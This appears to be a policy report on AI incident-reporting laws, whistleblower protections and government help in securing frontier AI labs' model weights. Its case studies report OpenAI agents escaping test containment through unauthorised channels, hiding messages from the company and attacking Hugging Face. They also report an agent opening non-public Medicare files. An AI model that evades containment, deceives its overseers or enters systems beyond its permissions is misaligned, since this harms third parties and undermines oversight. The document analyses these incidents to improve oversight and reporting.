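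Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. His office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argues that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover. Those developers would have to report incidents, dangerous capabilities, and any attempted theft of weights that they thought had a credible chance of success.

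| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty | Bill |
| Theft of weights without injury | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if serious | Covered, including credible attempts |
| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered | Only as background to a serious incident | Covered if only luck prevented serious harm |
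| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a cyberattack or stolen weights | 7 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning or reasonably suspecting that the company's model was involved | Knowing or reasonably believing that it happened |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Commerce Secretary, who must inform leaders in Congress |

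Both state laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

When a reporting deadline starts matters almost as much as how long it is. A company's lawyers could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends. That argument would be weaker in New York, because under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) the 72 hours can begin as soon as the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

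California requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. Signatories to the EU code must also describe the chain of events and the causes. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's office can make rules about information after an incident, so it could ask for more than California does.

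The public will see little of what incident reports contain. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can get California's incident reports through a records request, and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. New York's first annual summary isn't due until January 2028.

Congress is considering other proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would set a 72-hour deadline. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier draft allowed 15 days, and three of the bill's four triggers don't require harm. A Senate bill listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) also aims to improve AI incident tracking.

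### How OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the dates below come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
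|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it; OpenAI contacts the company, not yet aware of its own role |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own internal systems and connects it to its cybersecurity tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two attacks are the same incident |
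| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood publish an independent one |

Some accounts date the start of the attack earlier. A timeline in Fortune (2026), based on dates from Hugging Face, begins on 9 July. The outside investigation started from 7 July because OpenAI had set the dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

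SB 53 was the only one of the American measures in force at the time, and it arguably, though not clearly, required OpenAI to report the incident. The public accounts don't mention any deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. OpenAI says its agents used unauthorised channels and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hiding messages from OpenAI might count as deception, but breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because it was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. A duty to report would also require that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

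If OpenAI did have that duty, the 15-day period could have started before it knew that Hugging Face was the victim. The period would start when OpenAI discovered that agents had deceived it, which may have been on 19 July or earlier. Fifteen days from 19 July is 3 August.

The EU code's five-day period, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July. It is still unclear whether the AI Act covers a research model that a company never intended to sell. Recital 115 gives the Commission some support for saying it does, because it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, but recitals aren't binding.

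Moran's bill would have fitted the case best, assuming Commerce had covered the model. It requires reports when a model tries to get unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour in tests only if the test was designed to produce that behaviour and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in ordinary use. With seven days to report from 20 July, the deadline would have been 27 July.

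The bill might also have produced an earlier warning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company dated the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months earlier. If OpenAI's staff had recognised in May that agents were evading controls, the seven-day deadline would have started then. But they may not have noticed the behaviour at the time, in which case no deadline would have helped.

### Why Australia waited 84 days

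On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. If it found out on 1 August, 44 days had passed, and if it found out on 31 August, 74 had. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days. Shortening the earlier period would have required OpenAI to check its agents' activity sooner or the Australian authorities to notice the access themselves.

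The next table shows when each deadline would have passed if the incident had qualified and the duty had been in force. For Medicare, it uses 31 August, the assumption most favourable to OpenAI.

| Duty | Hugging Face, counting from 20 July | Medicare, counting from 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | 3 September |
| EU code, 5 days | 25 July | 5 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 7 days | 27 July | 7 September |
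| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 15 September |

So even on that generous assumption, a notice on 10 September would have missed every deadline except California's. It would have met that one only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

But none of these measures would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Opening files doesn't by itself meet either state's definition, and the EU code concerns reports to European authorities. The Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents took place in Europe, so location may affect what it thinks it can pursue. Moran's bill would probably cover the unauthorised access, but the report would go to the Commerce Department, and the bill mentions sharing it only with other American agencies.

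Australia's data-breach law mainly requires organisations to report breaches of personal information they hold. This puts the duty on the victim, which may not know that a breach has occurred. A government in Australia's position would do better with a rule, or at least a written agreement, requiring a developer to promptly tell the owner of any outside system its AI agents enter without permission. The developer may be the only party with a full record of what the agent did.

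Victims can also report incidents sooner than developers. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it requires its emergency office to review only the developers' reports. Reviewing victims' reports would be worth the extra work when the developer may not yet know it is involved.

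### Whether early reports are worth the trouble

Early reporting mainly helps other people protect themselves. If an agent has broken into one company using a flaw in common software, other users of that software need to know before the developer has finished a report. Early notice also helps preserve evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm act legal, explains that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before a company realises what has happened.

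Early reports will often be wrong. The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack described one or two agents, but METR found roughly 700 attacking over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Such errors are more a reason to require corrections, as Moran's bill does, than to wait. An official who heard on 21 July that "one or two agents" had broken into Hugging Face could still have asked whether other companies were at risk.

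A company's lawyers may worry more about liability. A hurried report could become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt the kind of congressional inquiry that OpenAI has already faced. Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. The developer would still be liable if an authority proved the same facts from independent sources. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million a day.

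The limit on regulation could make it harder for agencies to fix problems that reports reveal. If a report revealed that a lab's test network had no working barrier to the internet, a regulator would want to require one. The bill might permit this, because it lets agencies use reports to prevent risks to national security or public safety, but a developer could argue that such an order is the kind of regulation the bill forbids. The drafters could avoid the dispute by banning penalties based on a report while explicitly allowing orders to fix what it reveals. The European Commission offers less protection. It says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will always hold in practice.

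Too many trivial reports are also a problem. Moran's bill would cover even failed attempts to get around safeguards, and agents may make these often. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a week and try to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000. The developer would have to file 100 reports a week. If an official needed two hours to read each one, that developer's reports alone would be full-time work for about five people, and an important report could easily go unread.

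The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national incident hub that would collect reports of hazards (situations likely to cause harm) as well as confirmed harms. It favors this broad scope because people haven't yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident, and a large collection would help officials develop useful categories. That is a good reason to collect minor events, but not to treat each one as urgent.

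A sensible rule would require immediate notice only when a person or model gets unauthorised access to weights, or an agent enters a system outside the company. The developer could report failed attempts monthly, as a count with a few examples. Governments could then see a sudden rise without receiving hundreds of separate reports. The EU code already lets companies report similar serious incidents together if they happen within the same reporting period.

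### What the law does for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report things that no incident law covers, such as a control that everyone ignores. California protects any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken the law and reports it to a government agency, and this now includes violations of SB 53. It also protects a smaller group, employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken.

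Specific promises in a company's published framework are useful to employees as well as regulators. If the company promises that two people approve every copy of the weights, an engineer who sees colleagues skipping the approval can report a violation of SB 53. If it promises only "appropriate controls", the engineer will find it much harder to know whether the law protects a report.

It is unclear who belongs to the smaller group. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly passed the law's computing threshold, so staff elsewhere couldn't be sure that SB 53 applied to their employer.

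An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal costs. Lawsuits probably deter companies more than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000.

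LawAI points out several gaps. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models. It also protects an employee's report of a catastrophic danger only if the danger meets the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. By contrast, New York's existing whistleblower law covers a serious danger to one person. Few engineers could estimate whether a stolen model would cause more than 50 deaths, so some may decide it is safer to say nothing.

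The EU's voluntary code lists avoiding retaliation only as an example of a healthy company culture. The example covers anyone who gives authorities information gained through work for the company, which should include contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive is binding, applies to breaches of the AI Act, and extends protection to contractors and whistleblowers' relatives.

### How to receive a warning safely

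SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell officers and directors about reports each quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. An internal report can be the fastest way to fix a problem. But LawAI notes that although employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, they are protected from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

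Employees can also go directly to the state attorney general, who runs a telephone hotline, or to a federal authority. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The EU AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Employees may fear being sued for revealing a company's secrets, but a 2016 US law protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law.

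An official can accidentally expose even a legally protected source. Suppose four people know about an emergency account that can copy the weights, and one of them tells a regulator. If the regulator asks the company about that account a week later, the company has only four suspects. It would be safer to ask several developers for a list of every account that can copy weights, and wait for the emergency account to appear on the company's list. Before asking the company anything, the official should ask the source how many other people know the information. The official can also protect the source by avoiding company email and devices, telling very few colleagues the source's name, and storing the name separately from the information.

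Officials shouldn't ask an employee to break into files or take documents, because an employee who does so could lose legal protection. It is often enough for the employee to say where the records are, because an authority with legal powers can demand them from the company.

### What insiders told researchers in 2024

In 2024, in coordination with the US State Department, a small company, Gladstone AI, interviewed people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs about security. It told The Washington Times (2024) that staff worked on laptops in coffee shops, and that some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider described a security official who didn't worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had publicly matched the lab's work, but Gladstone pointed out that a thief has good reason not to reveal what it stole.

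Interviews can reveal problems that government officials are unlikely to learn about from documents a company prepares for them. The security official's remark, for example, showed that someone responsible for protecting the weights misunderstood how spies behave. An access list could show who was able to copy the weights, but not that misunderstanding.

But the evidence was weak in other ways. The remark had passed from the security official to an AI worker, then through the insider and Gladstone to the newspaper. To protect its sources, Gladstone didn't say which lab had which problem, so labs couldn't correct mistakes and readers couldn't tell whether the problems were common. One of Gladstone's founders also claimed that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no evidence for this. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, OpenAI and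 Anthropic didn't comment, and the State Department said the findings didn't represent the government's views.

The interviews are also too old to show how secure the labs are now, and people who agree to talk may be more worried or aggrieved than their colleagues. Officials can still use such testimony to decide what to check. After hearing the story about laptops, for example, an official could ask each lab which devices outside its offices can run unreleased models, then compare the answers with the labs' device and login records.

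## Offer help that developers cannot get elsewhere

An official who learns of a weakness from an incident report or an insider still has to get the developer to fix it. One approach is to offer the developer help it can't buy. A government can warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, check job applicants against intelligence files, and have government hackers attack its network to test its defenses. Testing a network or tracing an intruder also teaches officials a good deal about how the developer works.

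Labs have begun to hire some of this expertise themselves. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But intelligence officers lose access to current classified files when they leave, so hiring them doesn't replace contact with the agencies.

The labs seem to need the help. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and it believed no leading developer's protections were yet sufficient, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic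 systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

| Help | What a government can add | What officials learn about the lab | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Knowledge of attackers' plans and methods | Whether the lab can find matching activity in its logs | Secrecy rules |
| Personnel vetting | Checks against intelligence files | How many people have sensitive access, and to what | Employment law and the risk of unfairness |
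| Penetration testing | Teams that attack as a state would | What an attacker could reach, and how soon the lab noticed | Scarce testers, and flaws the government wants to keep secret |
| Research on hardware and facilities | Money, secure sites and protective technology that it has kept to itself | What strong protection costs and how much it slows research | Tens of billions of dollars and years of work |

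### What President Trump ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told agencies to offer this kind of help. Section 4(c) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include all four kinds of help in the table, as well as better protection for data centres and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The section also mentions protection against malicious distillation.

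Because every item on the list is optional, an agency could arguably comply by sending companies an occasional bulletin. The memorandum depends on existing appropriations and gives companies no right to demand help. Under Section 4(c), the government also asks companies for nothing in return.

Another part of the memorandum could make help depend on a lab's relations with the administration. Under section 3(b), national security agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for sharing threat intelligence. A lab that fell out with the Pentagon might still receive warnings, but could not count on them. This makes little sense as security policy, since a theft from that lab would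 do as much harm as a theft from any other.

There appears to be no public list of the companies that have joined these partnerships or of the help they have received. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation that came out in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The center is apparently the renamed AI Security Center, through which the NSA was supposed to form its partnerships. But any company can download the practices, so they offer much less than a partnership would.

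The agencies are also reorganising. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a plan to have new NSA mission centres, including one for AI, fully operational in January 2027. The CIA has opened a single office for dealing with industry, and that office has already talked to Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. It seems to exist mainly to get technology for the CIA, so it may do little for the labs' security.

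CISA has more experience than any other agency in helping private companies defend themselves, but its role is surprisingly small. Section 4(c) doesn't name it. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it was also absent from the White House's AI task force in October. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that at the task force's 12 November meeting, its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

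Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, told the Financial Times that the companies would need more government support, including classified threat assessments. This suggests that they weren't getting enough support two months after the deadline. But she may not know about secret arrangements, and she had already proposed such government help.

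### Threat intelligence that engineers can use

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has broken into the company that makes a lab's door-entry system. The NSA classifies the report to protect its source. To read it, somebody at the lab needs a security clearance, an official reason to see it and an approved place to read it. Getting a clearance can take many months.

Clearances solve only part of the problem, because the lab's head of security may read the report but be forbidden to share it with the engineers who maintain the doors if they have no clearance. Nevo wants the government to clear key industry staff faster and to send both regular and emergency reports about threats to AI systems. Faster clearances would help executives decide how much to spend on security, but an unclassified note would often be more useful to the engineers: "Check for remote logins to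 your door system since March, and replace this component."

Agencies often classify more than they need to, partly because officials can go to prison for leaking a secret but are rarely punished for withholding a useful warning. A government could counter this by requiring every classified report about a threat to a lab to include a version that engineers can read, and by tracking how many days each version takes to reach them.

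*After Mythos*, a plan by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central hub for information about AI risks. The office would combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from developers and evaluators, and send warnings to agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. Hub staff might recognize a threat when two agencies each have only part of the evidence. But requiring the hub's approval could also delay warnings to labs, so urgent notices should probably go directly to the lab, with a copy to the hub.

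Better intelligence could also improve staff training. OpenAI has given employees a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI parent at a playground and asks about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The FBI could tell labs whether spies are making approaches like this and which teams they target.

### Vetting staff

Government files might show that an applicant's former employer was a front for an intelligence service. A commercial background check is unlikely to reveal this, though it can confirm a degree or find a criminal record. Gekker and colleagues' priorities include government-supported checks and continued monitoring of people with sensitive access.

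State law makes it awkward for companies to do deeper checks themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that California employers who commission certain investigative reports must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company might have to show a suspected spy its evidence. If the government did the check, it could keep the evidence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also exempt a few sensitive roles from parts of the state rules. Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent for special employment rules.

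Keeping the evidence secret also means that an innocent applicant can't correct a mistake in a file they have never seen. Mistakes would be common even with a good check. Suppose 500 people have access to unreleased models and one of them is a spy. A check that has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the spy, and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else, would flag about 15 innocent people. A flag should therefore lead to further inquiry and perhaps temporary limits on access, not automatic dismissal. People who lose a security clearance can normally appeal, and lab employees should likewise be able to appeal to a reviewer who is cleared to examine the evidence.

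A check at hiring also misses anything that happens later. On 13 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors charged with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites a court filing that says he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The article adds that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in the kingdom. Mint reports that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that he was charged with unlawful recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

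Even if the allegations are true, the public account doesn't show whether vetting would have caught him. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who said the case showed the need for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. Such limits work against any insider, including one with a clean record.

### Whether to exclude foreign staff

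Some officials want to go further than vetting. Members of the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at technology companies a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Officials also considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order because industry objected, according to reporting in The Information cited by Just Security. Later that month, Anthropic briefly cut off its foreign staff from two models because of export controls.

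The best argument for exclusion is that some people are vulnerable to coercion through no fault of their own. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials there can threaten an employee's relatives. Vetting may find past contact with a foreign intelligence service, but it can't reliably predict how someone will respond to a future threat.

A ban on foreign nationals would deprive the labs of many skilled people, though published figures don't show exactly how many. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That includes people who have since become American citizens, whom a ban wouldn't affect. Another survey found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, but it counted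 researchers around the world rather than employees of American labs. Some of the people excluded would probably go to work for competitors in China, which actively recruits them.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who sold secrets to Moscow for years, were both born in the United States and held clearances. Singling people out by origin can do harm even without a formal ban. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against espionage and technology theft, and conceded that the programme had helped create a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Employees who believe they are under suspicion may also be less willing to report a threat from a foreign government.

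Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance investigation, followed by ongoing checks.

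Labs could adapt the technology control plans that defence and semiconductor companies use to decide who may see export-controlled information. For example, they could add logging of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

The questions about foreign contacts come from American arms-export rules, which look at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and financial ties. This is fairer than judging by passport alone, but the burden would still fall mostly on the same people, because anyone with parents in Shanghai will have travel and contacts to explain. A lab can reduce the unfairness by asking everyone in a given role the same questions, including Americans, and by treating a family visit as a reason for a conversation rather than a refusal.

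Some restrictions by nationality would remain. The arms-export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to exclude them from tests designed to produce weapons-related information. Just Security argues that the restriction should not extend to models in general. Graded vetting is the better policy on the present evidence because it concentrates on the few people who could do the most damage, though it still depends on the lab knowing who they are.

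### Government teams that attack the lab

Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems. The agencies would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and employees' logins. The lab would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers can do some of this, but they don't have a state's tools or experience. Without such tests, a lab's claim to be at SL4 or SL5 would rest largely on its design documents.

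The agencies may not want to use their best methods. If a team gets in through a secret flaw in common software and explains how, the lab will fix the flaw and perhaps tell the software's maker, and the government will lose a tool for spying abroad. The testers could instead start with the access that the flaw would have provided and see how far they get. The lab would then learn whether its inner defences work, but not how to close the original way in. The CIA's role would also need careful legal planning, since American law bars the agency from internal security functions.

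Such teams are scarce. Quarterly tests at the five companies with CAISI agreements would mean 20 exercises a year. If each took ten people six weeks, the programme would occupy about 25 specialists full-time. A government can manage that, but the NSA also needs these people for other work.

A lab should ask exactly what the government is offering before it accepts. The "joint AI red-team exercises" in NSPM-11 could mean attacks on a lab's networks. But AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, and that wouldn't test the lab's defences.

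### Building systems that can resist a state

Some defences don't exist yet in a form that labs can buy. Nevo's sprint would develop them over two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies. Its aim is to make SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, available as an option if AI becomes important enough to need it. The main tasks would be:

- **Software:** The NSA would give labs better ways to audit their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for rewriting insecure software and proving that it works as intended.
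- **Hardware:** The government would license or release anti-tampering technology that it has so far kept to itself, fund research on chips that protect data while using it, and build sites where testers can attack AI hardware.
- **Supply chains:** The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, to find those that a hostile country makes or could tamper with on the way.
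- **Facilities:** Agencies would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally build full-scale data centres.

The last step would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo also suggests using the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need stronger protection. This would be too late if a thief had already copied the weights from where the lab trained them.

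Nevo says that developing these options wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible, but using them might. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the labs down. A lab might therefore welcome the research and still decline to use the results.

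The cheaper early steps are worth taking even if the government never builds the large data centres. Rosen and Covino want a small secure pilot for running models, to find out what advanced protection costs and whether it works. NSPM-11 separately called for a plan within 90 days for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range. Both are for the government's own national security work, but the lessons could be useful to developers too.

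Rosen and Covino also propose that the NSA extend its existing partnership model to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. The NSA already gives defence contractors free services, such as a filter that blocks their computers from connecting to known attackers' addresses. If a lab used the filter, the NSA could learn that one of the lab's computers had tried to contact a foreign intelligence server, perhaps before the lab noticed. The NSA might also see some of the lab's other internet traffic, so the agreement would have to specify what the agency can keep and for how long. Labs may be particularly wary because, as DiMolfetta reported, the NSA also wants access to all their models.

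### Sharing between companies

Labs can also warn each other. If an applicant with an invented work history applied to three labs, each might see only a slightly odd application, but by sharing information they would recognize an attempt to plant somebody. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader AI information-sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security and similar to the one banks have had since 1999.

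The Forum is small, so members can get to know and trust one another. A center could include the cloud companies, chip suppliers and smaller developers that an attacker might go through first. It could also remove the name of the company that sent a warning. But there are so few frontier labs that competitors may guess the source, and a lab may fear that those competitors will use news of a breach to win its customers.

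Both arrangements work best for facts about attackers, such as malicious addresses and false company names, because sharing these exposes little about a lab's own defences. Sharing lists of suspected applicants is riskier, because a mistaken entry could keep an innocent person out of the whole industry. Labs should instead share the suspicious pattern, such as a fake reference or a reused phone number, and let each company investigate for itself.

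Shared definitions also help. The October practices define near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits. According to the National Law Review, an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it. That distinction lets labs tell each other whether they have a containment problem or an intruder. Companies' legal protection for sharing information about attacks depends on the 2015 law that was due to expire on 11 December. Congress could help by renewing it for several years.

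### How specialists ranked government help

The July 2026 priorities survey by Gekker and colleagues offers some guidance on where to start. Fourteen people at a workshop scored possible projects for importance, and seven other experts judged how difficult the projects would be. The researchers combined these judgements to rank the projects by cost-effectiveness, where "cost" includes the effort of coordinating organisations as well as money.

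| Form of help | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and incident reports | 2 | 6 |
| Public-private partnerships on security | 6 | Outside the top ten |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | Outside the top ten | 2 |
| Government background checks | Outside the top ten | 10 |

The surveyed experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance. Information sharing was one of only two projects in both top tens, so it is a sensible place to begin. The experts seem to have thought partnerships valuable but hard to set up. Too few experts took part for a difference of one or two places to mean much. The high rank for red-teaming specifications also calls for some caution, because Irregular, which helped design the survey, sells that service.

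### What a developer owes in return

Help is most likely to work when a lab wants to fix a problem but can't, and will do much less for a lab that knows about the problem but has other priorities. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had warned its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. According to NDTV, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, a problem OpenAI didn't need classified intelligence to fix.

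OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One source said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The move followed the Hugging Face break-in and the publicity about it. The timing doesn't prove that either caused the move, but there is no sign that an offer of government help did.

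Better evidence that unconditional help has some effect comes from outside AI. In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations whose internet-connected devices had flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. The organisations fixed, shielded or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49 per cent. Some would have done so without a warning, and labs are more skilled than many of these organisations. But about half the devices stayed exposed after a free and specific warning, so a government shouldn't assume that a lab will act on the warnings it receives.

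Conditions can improve the odds, provided that they don't drive labs away from a voluntary scheme. A reasonable approach is to ask for more as the help becomes more expensive:

| Help | What the lab should agree to |
|---|---|
| Warning of a likely attack | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, tell the agency whether it found matching activity |
| Vetting | Keep a current list of sensitive roles, and treat everyone in the same role alike |
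| Penetration test | Fix serious findings by a deadline, allow a second test and give the results to the board |
| Public money for hardware or a secure site | Maintain an agreed level of protection and let inspectors check it |

A government shouldn't hold back a warning to win concessions, because other people would suffer if the attack succeeded. It has a stronger claim to something in return when it pays for a lab's protection. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. But if the government accepts that responsibility without conditions, a lab may cut its own security budget and wait for public money. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official and deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the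 labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

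## Choose the rules and incentives that change practice

A developer can turn down every kind of help. If it knows its weights are badly protected but would rather spend the money on training, a government has to change the developer's incentives. It can fine the developer, refuse to buy from it, restrict who may use its models, or get it to make a public promise it would be embarrassed to break. American officials and legislators used or considered all of these in 2026, but no federal rule yet sets a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

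### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues drew on their study of other regulated industries to outline four ways of governing security at AI labs. In three, somebody sets standards, checks whether companies meet them and acts when they don't. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation, in which a government can offer companies threat warnings, staff vetting and penetration tests.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Voluntary collaboration |
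|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A regulator that Congress creates out of CAISI | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | A consortium of developers | Companies and agencies |
| Who must comply | Every developer above a threshold of training computation | Developers whose models agencies use | Developers that join | Nobody |
| What it requires | Basic controls, plus results such as keeping state hackers away from the weights | Controls that get stricter as the government's data gets more sensitive | Controls that the members agree on | Whatever each company chooses |
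| How somebody checks | Inspections, quarterly reports, government penetration tests | Outside assessors, regular scans for weaknesses | Outside assessors, regular scans for weaknesses | No common check |
| What follows a failure | A repair plan, then fines, suspension of work and public naming | A repair plan, then loss of authorisation | A repair plan, then loss of the certificate and public naming | Nothing |
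| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Medium | Light | Light |

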